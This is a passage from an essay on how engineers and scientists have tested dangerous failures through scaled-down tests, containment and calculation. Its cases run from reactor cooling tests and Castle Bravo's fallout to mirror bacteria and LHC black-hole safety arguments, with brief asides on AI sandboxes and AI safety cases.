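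Those listeners' objection was reasonable, because a small rig can greatly exaggerate the effects of hot walls and narrow passages. But the rig had shown a way for emergency cooling to fail, and nobody had comparable evidence that a large reactor was immune. The AEC adopted stricter interim requirements, effective immediately and without the usual comment period. A failure in a small model is enough reason to treat that failure as credible again, even if a success in the same model would not be enough to rule it out.

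The AEC was already building a larger test reactor in Idaho, later known as the Loss of Fluid Test facility, or LOFT. It originally planned to destroy the reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* describes how operators were to break an 18-inch coolant pipe, delay the control rods, withhold the emergency water and study the fuel as it melted. AEC regulators wondered whether they could learn anything relevant about large reactors from a meltdown in a small one. The AEC eventually changed the purpose to testing emergency cooling and the computer programs that predicted it. After long delays, the first large-break tests with a nuclear core began in 1978.

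LOFT had about one-fiftieth the volume and power of a commercial plant, and its fuel rods were half the normal length. Time reported that in one test the core reached 516 °C, far below the melting point of the metal around the fuel, before emergency water cooled it. According to the OECD LOFT Project (1990), temperatures in the large-break tests stayed well below those in the calculations used to license reactors.

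This result was encouraging, but it was partly due to LOFT's small size. Early in each test accident, water briefly wetted and cooled the fuel again, and engineers thought this would matter much less in a full-size core. British experts later designed a LOFT test to minimise this effect, and the emergency system passed that test too. The data were most useful for checking the computer programs, which engineers could then apply to full-size plants.

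To investigate the question Semiscale had raised, Germany, Japan and the United States ran a joint programme costing about $500 million. They split the accident into parts and tested some of them in rigs much larger than Semiscale. One German rig reproduced the upper part of a reactor vessel and its main pipes at full size, but used steam supplied from outside instead of a nuclear core. Damerell and Simons (1993), in *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program*, reported that almost all the emergency water injected next to the broken pipe was lost, but most of the water injected farther away got through, and the bottom of the vessel filled in time. Semiscale had therefore found a real effect, but its vessel was too narrow to show how that effect varied from one side of a large reactor to the other.

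LOFT ended with a small-scale meltdown. In July 1985, operators let the central fuel bundle overheat to more than 1,800 °C and then flooded it with water. The water cooled the bundle, but first it supplied steam that reacted with the hot metal around the fuel. The highest temperatures and about 80% of the hydrogen came during this stage. The bundle released 2% to 5% of its fission products before the flooding and another 14% during it. A test of the heating stage alone would have missed most of the release.

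### Nuclear weapons below full yield

Weapons designers have also used reduced tests. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb with a yield of about 50 megatons over the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. Its designers had intended it to be capable of about 100 megatons but roughly halved the yield for the test, largely to limit fallout. The result left little doubt that the full version would work. A safety test, however, would have needed to measure the full version's fallout, and this test was a poor guide to that because halving the yield had cut the fallout by far more than half.

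During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos scientists needed to know whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion. A plane crash or a fire might set off the conventional explosive in a weapon at a single point. An ordinary test would have broken the moratorium and, if the weapon was unsafe, caused the nuclear explosion they feared.

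They instead ran experiments so limited that any nuclear energy released was less than that of a pound of TNT, and checked whether a chain reaction had begun to grow. Two Los Alamos scientists, Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, described the work in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). The experiments revealed safety problems in some weapons of the time, but engineers could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed.

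The US acceptance criterion, in the form the government later adopted, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a detonation at any one point will produce a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 3 million trials without a failure. Weapons engineers instead study the worst case they can identify, combining a few experiments with calculation. Small experiments help because engineers can measure a growing chain reaction well before it releases a dangerous amount of energy. The SPERT engineers had no such early sign of their explosion.

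### Solar geoengineering

Some proposals would cool the planet by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (*Science*, 2010) that nobody could test this without doing it at full scale.

They gave two main reasons. A small release could show how droplets form in clean air, but a real programme would keep adding sulphur to an existing cloud. Much of the new sulphur would enlarge the droplets already there, which would then reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner. Researchers could study this only in an established cloud, which winds would spread around the world. A volcanic eruption is not a full substitute, because it usually injects its sulphur all at once into fairly clean air.

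The other reason was that natural variation in temperature and rainfall from year to year would hide a small effect. Robock and his colleagues thought that detecting the climate's response would take a large intervention lasting about a decade. If each year's variation is independent, averaging over *n* years reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a test one-tenth as strong would need 100 times as many years, or about a millennium. A full-strength test could disrupt the monsoon rains and the food supply of a very large number of people.

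Douglas MacMynowski, David Keith and two colleagues replied in *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011) that a test below full strength could still measure part of the climate's response. Researchers could vary the intervention in a regular pattern over several years and look for the same pattern in the climate record, which would help separate the response from slow natural changes. The four accepted that such a test would leave considerable uncertainty about the long-term response, and that rainfall in any one region would be especially hard to measure.

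Supporters of research also point out that small experiments can answer questions about chemistry and droplets. Harvard researchers planned to release at most about two kilograms of material from a balloon, but the university ended the project in 2024 before they did. An experiment of that size would have been very safe but would have revealed nothing about the monsoon.

A programme could also start small and grow, since the droplets fall out of the air within a year or two of the last release, which makes geoengineering easier to stop than a gene drive. But the early years would effectively be deployment, and the effects on rainfall might become clear only after the intervention was large enough to cause harm. Robock's objection is therefore strongest for the regional effects that people would most want to know about in advance.

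### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of individual proteins, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as medicines.

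In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade enough of these defences to cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and to spread through the environment with little to stop it. Some of the group, including Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away.

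Researchers can test parts of this argument safely. They can expose immune cells to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. They can also grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness. Because chemistry is symmetric, if an ordinary bacterium can live on these nutrients, its mirror image should grow on them equally well. Some ordinary bacteria can, which counts against the common objection that a mirror bacterium would starve because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness.

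These experiments do not show whether a whole mirror bacterium could multiply inside an animal and overcome all of the animal's defences together. To find out, scientists would have to make the bacterium, which a laboratory accident or theft could then release. Adamala and her colleagues did not think that built-in safeguards, such as making the bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, were reliable enough to justify creating one. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but the most direct way to get that evidence would be to make them.

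Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to stopping research on mirror molecules. He thought a complete mirror organism was a long way off and feared that broad restrictions would hold back useful science. Adamala's group also wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, so the practical dispute is about where research should stop. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror medicines much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror cell.

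In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the dangers in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it. Without a plan, preventing the first mirror bacterium depends mainly on scientists refusing to make it and funders refusing to pay for it.

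## Building a place that can hold the failure

If no smaller test will do, engineers may still be able to cause the full failure in a facility that contains the harm. They have to work out what the facility must hold, how much margin to add, and how to test the barrier itself. They also have to compare the cost with what the programme is worth.

A barrier has to be much more reliable for a deliberate failure than for an accidental one. Suppose a programme will accept a one-in-a-million chance that a test harms anyone outside. If the test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a barrier that fails once in a thousand times is good enough, because the two chances multiply to one in a million. If engineers cause the failure on purpose, the barrier can fail only once in a million times, and showing that directly would take 3 million successful trials. Engineers therefore have to know how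 severe the failure can be and then show that the barrier can withstand much more.

### A steel vessel for the first atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, planned to hold its first test inside a steel vessel. The bomb used conventional explosive to squeeze a plutonium core until a nuclear explosion began. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that the explosive might go off without starting the nuclear explosion and scatter scarce, poisonous plutonium across the countryside. According to the Department of Energy's *Testing the Bomb*, in January 1944 he agreed to a test on condition that his scientists could recover the plutonium.

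The vessel, Jumbo, had to hold only the conventional explosion. Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture* puts the charge at about 5,000 pounds. Engineers could test a barrier against such a load, and they tried small versions, called Jumbinos, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. These tests were valuable because the early calculations were wrong. *Trinity*, the test director's official report (Bainbridge, 1976), records that the best steel vessels could hold only about half the predicted charge. Engineers reanalysed the stresses and changed the design, and scale tests supported the new version.

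Jumbo was 25 feet long and weighed 214 tons. It cost $12 million, and several manufacturers refused the job, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The Trinity Test Site* (2020). The alternatives were also awkward. Bainbridge's team considered burying the bomb in sand, but even the more efficient arrangement needed 15,000 times the explosive's weight, or about 37,500 tons. A water tank needed only 50 to 100 times the explosive's weight.

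The scientists gave up on containment in March 1945, a month before the manufacturer finished Jumbo. Plutonium production had risen, so they could accept losing some, and they had become more confident that the bomb would work. The vessel would also have spoiled the blast measurements, which were one of the main reasons for the test.

Jumbo could also have made some outcomes more dangerous. Bainbridge wrote that a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than 500 tons of TNT would vaporise it, but one of 100 to 300 tons would throw out fragments that endangered people and equipment. Even if the bomb failed completely, plutonium trapped inside the steel walls could have started a chain reaction unless engineers added boron. The planners were preparing for yields of 100 to 10,000 tons, with 4,000 the most likely, and Jumbo could not have survived any of them. The bomb exploded in the open on 16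 July 1945 with a yield of about 20,000 tons.

### Distance and the Castle Bravo test

Hydrogen bombs were far too powerful for any vessel to contain, so the United States tested them in the Marshall Islands and relied on distance to protect people. On 1 March 1954 it exploded an experimental device called Bravo, part of the Castle test series, on a reef at Bikini Atoll. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the yield as 15 megatons, when the planners had expected 6. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers underestimated how much the lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Only 40% of the lithium was the lighter isotope, lithium-6, and the usual account is that they expected the rest to contribute almost nothing. As of 2014, the US government had not declassified the details of the mistake.

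In *Castle Bravo*, an official US history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) dispute the common claim that this mistake caused the fallout that reached inhabited islands. Eleven days before the test, the designers told the task force running it that a yield of 15 megatons was unlikely but that safety plans should allow for it. The task force's policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield, so its plans already covered an explosion of this size.

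The worse mistake was in the fallout forecast. The planners assumed the dangerous debris would start in a column about 15 miles wide, reaching up to the stratosphere. They expected anything that rose higher to stay up long enough to spread out and lose most of its radioactivity. The 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952 had seemed to support this, since scientists could account for only about 5% of its debris. As a precaution, the task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship, and afterwards found no contamination from Mike on the atoll.

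The task force added safety margins for Bravo. It planned for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, counted smaller particles than before, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. None of these changes corrected the assumed width of the cloud. Bravo threw up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, and its cloud spread to about 100 miles across. Coarse radioactive grains fell quickly from the stratosphere and began to reach Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, within five hours.

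The planners underestimated the width of the fallout source by much more than they underestimated the yield. The source was nearly seven times as wide as they had assumed, while the explosion was 2.5 times as large as expected. Under a common scaling rule, the distances that fallout reaches grow with the cube root of the yield, so the larger explosion should have increased them by only about 36%. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. As evidence they cite Union, a later test in the series with a yield of about 7 megatons, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

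Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, an Air Force fallout analyst, claimed afterwards that a simple extrapolation from a small surface test in Nevada would have shown the danger and stopped the shot. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that naval scientists had made such an extrapolation months earlier, and that it put the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous area. The Nevada device yielded only 1.1 kilotons, so the cube-root rule meant stretching its fallout pattern by a factor of about 24 to match Bravo. It had also exploded over dry desert soil instead of wet coral. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), publicly blamed a change in the wind, but the forecast for the important upper winds was wrong by only about 10 degrees, within the normal error.

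About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The United States evacuated 236 of them, along with 28 American military personnel, but did not begin moving the people of Rongelap until two days after the test. Aerial surveys implied that someone who stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo's fallout, not counting what they ate or breathed in. The limit for AEC personnel was 3.9 roentgens. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from US tests might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to an article held by the National Security Archive.

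The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen on the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the official Danger Area. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. The Danger Area was meant to stop foreign observers from learning the yields of the devices, though it looked like a safety boundary. For fallout, the task force used a separate wedge-shaped zone, 500 miles long, which it pointed downwind before each test. After the fishermen's exposure became public, the US Pacific commander declared a new danger zone ten times as large.

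Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, because the fireball would not have drawn up material from the reef. The planners rejected this for the Castle tests partly because their instruments needed the device to be in an exact, fixed position. As with Jumbo, the scientists would have learned less from the safer arrangement. The planners also doubted that an aircraft could safely carry such heavy experimental devices.

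### Burying the explosion

Under a 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground and to keep radioactive debris within their borders. An underground explosion opens a cavity and compresses the surrounding rock, which engineers rely on to trap the gas.

Containment failed at the Nevada Test Site on 18 December 1970, in a test called Baneberry. The 10-kiloton device was buried 270 metres down, according to an account by the law firm Stephens & Stephens. Radioactive gas broke through to the surface and formed a cloud that rose about 3 kilometres. Fallout fell on 86 workers, and monitors tracked it as far as the Canadian border. War History Online reports that the site closed for six months.

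AEC investigators blamed the Baneberry failure on an unexpectedly large amount of water in the surrounding rock. *A scenario for the containment failure of Baneberry*, a later analysis by Systems, Science and Software, concluded that the rock around the device was more than half clay and too weak to form the expected seal. In *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the Office of Technology Assessment said that the original explanation involving an undetected water table had been discredited. It suspected a combination of wet clay, a buried ridge of hard rock that reflected the blast, and a nearby fault that let the gas escape, but still called the exact cause a mystery.

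Burial is harder to verify than a steel vessel because the barrier is different at every site. Engineers can load a scale model of a vessel until it bursts. They can drill samples from the rock around a nuclear device, but the first full test of the seal is the explosion. A long record of contained explosions is also weak evidence about the next site, since the rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same barrier.

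The testing programme responded by examining each site more closely before a test. An interview held by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) covers the Baneberry investigation and the creation of a Containment Evaluation Panel, which reviewed the plans for later tests. By the late 1980s, 126 tests since Baneberry had released a total of about 54,000 curies of radioactive material. Failed containment and slow leaks accounted for only about 11,500 curies. Most of the rest was released after a single test, Mighty Oak, when operators cleared contaminated gas from the tunnels under controlled conditions.

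### Catching a rocket's exhaust

A nuclear rocket engine can't work in a sealed vessel, because it has to blow large amounts of hot hydrogen out of a nozzle. The test facility has to let the hydrogen through and catch the radioactive material. Project Rover's early engineers released the exhaust into the open air, as they did the cloud from the Kiwi-TNT test.

In 1972 Los Alamos engineers tried to do better with the Nuclear Furnace, a small reactor for testing rocket fuel cheaply. Fisher, Norris and Rose described its runs in *Adsorption of Radiokrypton on Activated Charcoal in the Presence of Hydrogen* as the first in which engineers removed the radioactivity from a rocket reactor's hydrogen before burning the hydrogen in a flare. They studied activated charcoal as a way to trap krypton, which is difficult to remove chemically because it hardly reacts with anything.

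This showed that engineers could clean the exhaust of a small reactor during planned runs. A test to find out how an engine fails would demand more of the equipment. If the core broke up, as one of Rover's earlier cores had, the exhaust could suddenly contain far more radioactive material, some of it solid fuel. A cleaning system designed for normal exhaust might clog or burst when people outside most needed it.

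Engineers would have needed a larger system of this kind for Timberwind, a secret US nuclear rocket programme. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the Timber Wind Special Access Program* (1992), the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization began the research in 1987. The organisation wanted rockets that could intercept enemy missiles quickly and lift heavy weapons into space. In October 1992, Congress's audit office, GAO, testified that these requirements "appear to be fading", because missile-defence planners now preferred ground-based interceptors and small satellites. The organisation had formally ended the programme in fiscal year 1991.

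The Air Force then took over the work and aimed to run a prototype engine on the ground, but its programme ended before it could do so. In its testimony, GAO gave an explanation unrelated to containment for the missile-defence organisation's loss of interest, but did not settle why the Air Force stopped. A ground test had by then become the programme's main goal, so the cost of a suitable facility may have mattered more to the Air Force than it had to the missile-defence organisation.

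The next attempt was DRACO, a joint project of NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology. To avoid a nuclear ground test, its engineers planned to test the engine on the ground without nuclear fuel and then run the reactor in orbit, according to SatNews' *DARPA + NASA collaborate on nuclear thermal rocket (NTR) engine* (2023). DARPA (2023) said that, as a safety precaution, the reactor would start only once it reached space. NASA committed up to $300 million.

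Testing a reactor in orbit uses distance as the barrier and avoids the cost of cleaning the exhaust. But each test needs a launch, and engineers cannot easily examine the reactor afterwards the way Rover's engineers examined their broken core.

Ground testing was also a problem for DRACO. Machi reported in Aviation Week's *Nuclear Reactor Test Requirements Put DRACO Launch Plans On Hold* that the launch planned for 2027 had been postponed indefinitely. R&D World attributed the delay to the difficulty of testing the reactor safely on the ground and fitting it into the spacecraft. An engineer at the Aerospace Corporation also pointed to a shortage of ground-test facilities, according to *Some parts of Trump's proposed budget for NASA are literally draconian*.

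In 2025 NASA disclosed that DARPA had cancelled the project, but its budget request did not explain why, The Space Review reported. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, later said that the costs no longer matched the benefits, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). SpaceX had made launches much cheaper since the project began, so there was less to gain from a more efficient engine. Ground testing delayed DRACO, but it was not the main reason officials gave for ending it. The delay probably still hurt the project, because it gave ordinary rockets more time to become cheaper.

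A programme with this kind of hazard should budget for the test facility from the start. If the programme is not worth the cost of the facility, its managers can look for a safer design or a useful partial test, or they can stop. Testing without adequate containment would look cheaper to them only because people outside the programme would suffer some of the harm, as they did in the Marshall Islands.

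### Tumour-virus DNA in a sealed laboratory

Biologists have had more success using containment to test a failure they feared. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a laboratory course, learned that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) recounts Pollack's fear that the altered bacteria might cause cancer in people.

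In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could resume. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on these discussions, although some scientists who had not been at Asilomar disagreed with the meeting's aims, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes.

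Matching containment to the estimated risk makes sense when people understand the risk, since it avoids expensive precautions for harmless work. It is less safe when the purpose of the experiment is to find out how large the risk is. Bravo's planners and Baneberry's engineers designed their containment around a prediction, and in both cases it failed because the prediction was wrong. AI sandboxes have the same problem if developers have to guess what a model can do before testing it.

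Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH avoided much of this problem by using a maximum-containment laboratory, a type of facility built for the most dangerous microbes. They could work without an accurate estimate of how dangerous their altered bacteria were, as long as they were confident that the bacteria would be no harder to contain than those microbes.

The team used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They inserted its DNA into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, fed or injected the live bacteria into mice, and checked whether the mice became infected with the virus. The test was demanding because even a small amount of active virus should have been enough to infect a mouse.

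The living bacteria did not infect the mice. The researchers caused some infections by injecting purified DNA containing two copies of the virus's genes joined end to end, but the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. They concluded that putting the viral DNA into *E. coli* had made it much less dangerous, and published their results in March 1979.

NIH had already relaxed its rules by then. Its revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The published papers therefore cannot have caused that change, but they supported the case for relaxing the rules further. NIH did so in 1980 for most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

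Critics doubted that the results justified such a broad conclusion, and in 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. The team had tested one virus in a weakened strain of one bacterium. A different gene might cause harm without producing a whole virus, for example by making a toxin or hormone in the gut. The viral DNA also remained active if it got into the right cells. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* reports that DNA copied in the same kind of weakened *E. coli* efficiently gave cultured rat cells the abnormal growth typical of tumours. The mouse experiments were good evidence that the bacteria did not deliver polyoma DNA in a form that caused infection, but much weaker evidence about other genes and microbes.

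A laboratory like this would not make every biological hazard safe to test. If Rowe and Martin's bacteria had escaped, the weakened strain would probably have died out. A mirror bacterium might instead spread without limit, so a single escape could be irreversible. A laboratory holding mirror bacteria would need a far lower chance of failure, and its operators would find it very hard to prove they had achieved it.

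## When calculation has to replace the test

Engineers who cannot safely cause a failure at any scale or in any facility may still be able to calculate whether it can happen. Weinberg distrusted such calculations for reactor accidents, but physicists have relied on them to rule out much worse hazards, including the destruction of the Earth.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of nuclear weapons. They included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Bethe later described what happened there that year in an interview Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough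 explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Konopinski later did more detailed calculations at Los Alamos, which he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They asked whether newly heated air would gain more energy from fusion than it lost. Electrons in very hot air emit radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion replaces that energy faster than it escapes.

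When the physicists were unsure of a figure, they chose one that made a runaway reaction more likely. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. Even so, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the air would lose only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. That ratio is not very reassuring by itself, because the designers of Castle Bravo later misjudged the bomb's yield by a larger factor.

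The margin was much wider for the amount of air a bomb could heat. In a small pocket of air, the particles from each reaction would fly out before heating it. The bomb would therefore have to heat a ball of air roughly 100 metres across to that temperature. By the report's figures, this would take more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb fuel, all of it fissioning and passing all its energy to the air. The bomb in the 1945 test fissioned about one kilogram. The Soviet 50-megaton bomb of 1961 released less than one three-hundredth of the energy required.

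Konopinski and his colleagues saw a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe, however, told Horgan that his only worry before the 1945 test was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work.

Compton may have thought about the risk differently. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he appeared to say that he had set a limit on it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives the limit as three in a million and the calculated risk as slightly lower. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

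Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up. Kent thought Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected the interview, but Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could have derived a probability. The physicists had compared energy gains with energy losses without estimating how likely they were to be wrong.

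### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this omission matters. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure is correct only if their argument is sound. Anyone relying on it also has to allow for the possibility that it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

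Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The total is then

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The same is true of any argument that replaces a test, including a safety case for an AI model.

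Ord and his colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

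These figures are a rough guide to how reliable a safety argument is. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which don't necessarily change a paper's conclusion, but journals retract only some of the papers that are seriously wrong. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a million chance of failing.

An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo's designers used a model that left out an important reaction. Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies more heat.

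One objection to the formula is that it would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it depends heavily on what counts as a plausible mechanism. Physicists had described in some detail how a collider might produce a black hole, and biologists have done the same for the spread of mirror bacteria.

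*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking even unlikely catastrophes seriously, considers a similar objection that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

A harder problem, which Ord and his colleagues admit, is that nobody knows how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed. A reader who chose one in a million instead of one in a thousand for this probability in the example above would get a total of about two in a billion. People who start with very different views of the hazard therefore cannot settle their dispute with the formula, although they can use it to see which number they disagree about.

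Supporting a conclusion with several arguments can reduce the risk from a flaw in any one of them. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But physicists trained in the same theories may make the same mistake, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### Experiments that nature has already run

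Sometimes the equivalent of a dangerous test has already occurred in nature. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists answered with evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the atmosphere for billions of years.

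CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had hit the Earth with at least as much collision energy as the LHC would produce. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun without destroying either.

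In the LHC, however, the beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, and whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. If that were a charged black hole, electric forces would slow it and stop it inside the Earth or the Sun. A neutral one could pass through both without doing damage, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun would not show that a slow neutral black hole was safe.

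Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap with white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The LHC could make black holes only if gravity was much stronger than expected at very short distances, as it would be in some theories with extra dimensions. Giddings and Mangano asked at what distance gravity would return to its normal strength, and found that the answer determined how quickly a black hole could grow:

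- **Below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre):** a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the solar system would come to its natural end first.
- **Above about 15 ångströms:** cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance is. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

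They also had two reasons to think the question would never arise. Standard theory predicts that such a small black hole would evaporate almost at once. One that failed to evaporate probably could not lose its electric charge either, so it would stop in the Earth or the Sun after all. Ord and his colleagues thought these arguments much stronger together than any one alone, because each applies if the one before it fails.

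They still did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. This standard may be too demanding, since a flaw would have to undermine all the arguments at once to defeat the safety case. But *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, points out that the last of those arguments rested on observations of eight particular white dwarfs.

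The case for safety had also changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one. CERN's 2003 review then relied on black holes evaporating, and the next year a prominent theorist questioned whether they do. The white dwarf argument followed in 2008.

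Johnson thought this might show that the physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, including Mangano, whose paper supplied its main argument. Ellis said in 2010 that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always answered the concern. The criticism led to a better argument, but the early assurances show how confident experts can be in an argument that later fails.

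Arguments based on the Earth's survival have another problem. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, we would still be living on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. By then, an American collider had been running for five years, and its safety case had overlooked the problem. They corrected the argument using the Earth's age relative to other planets, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Arguments based on the survival of white dwarfs largely avoid the problem, because people could exist whether or not those stars had survived.

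### How small a risk is small enough

The American machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same. Two teams of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this should not happen. They also used the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

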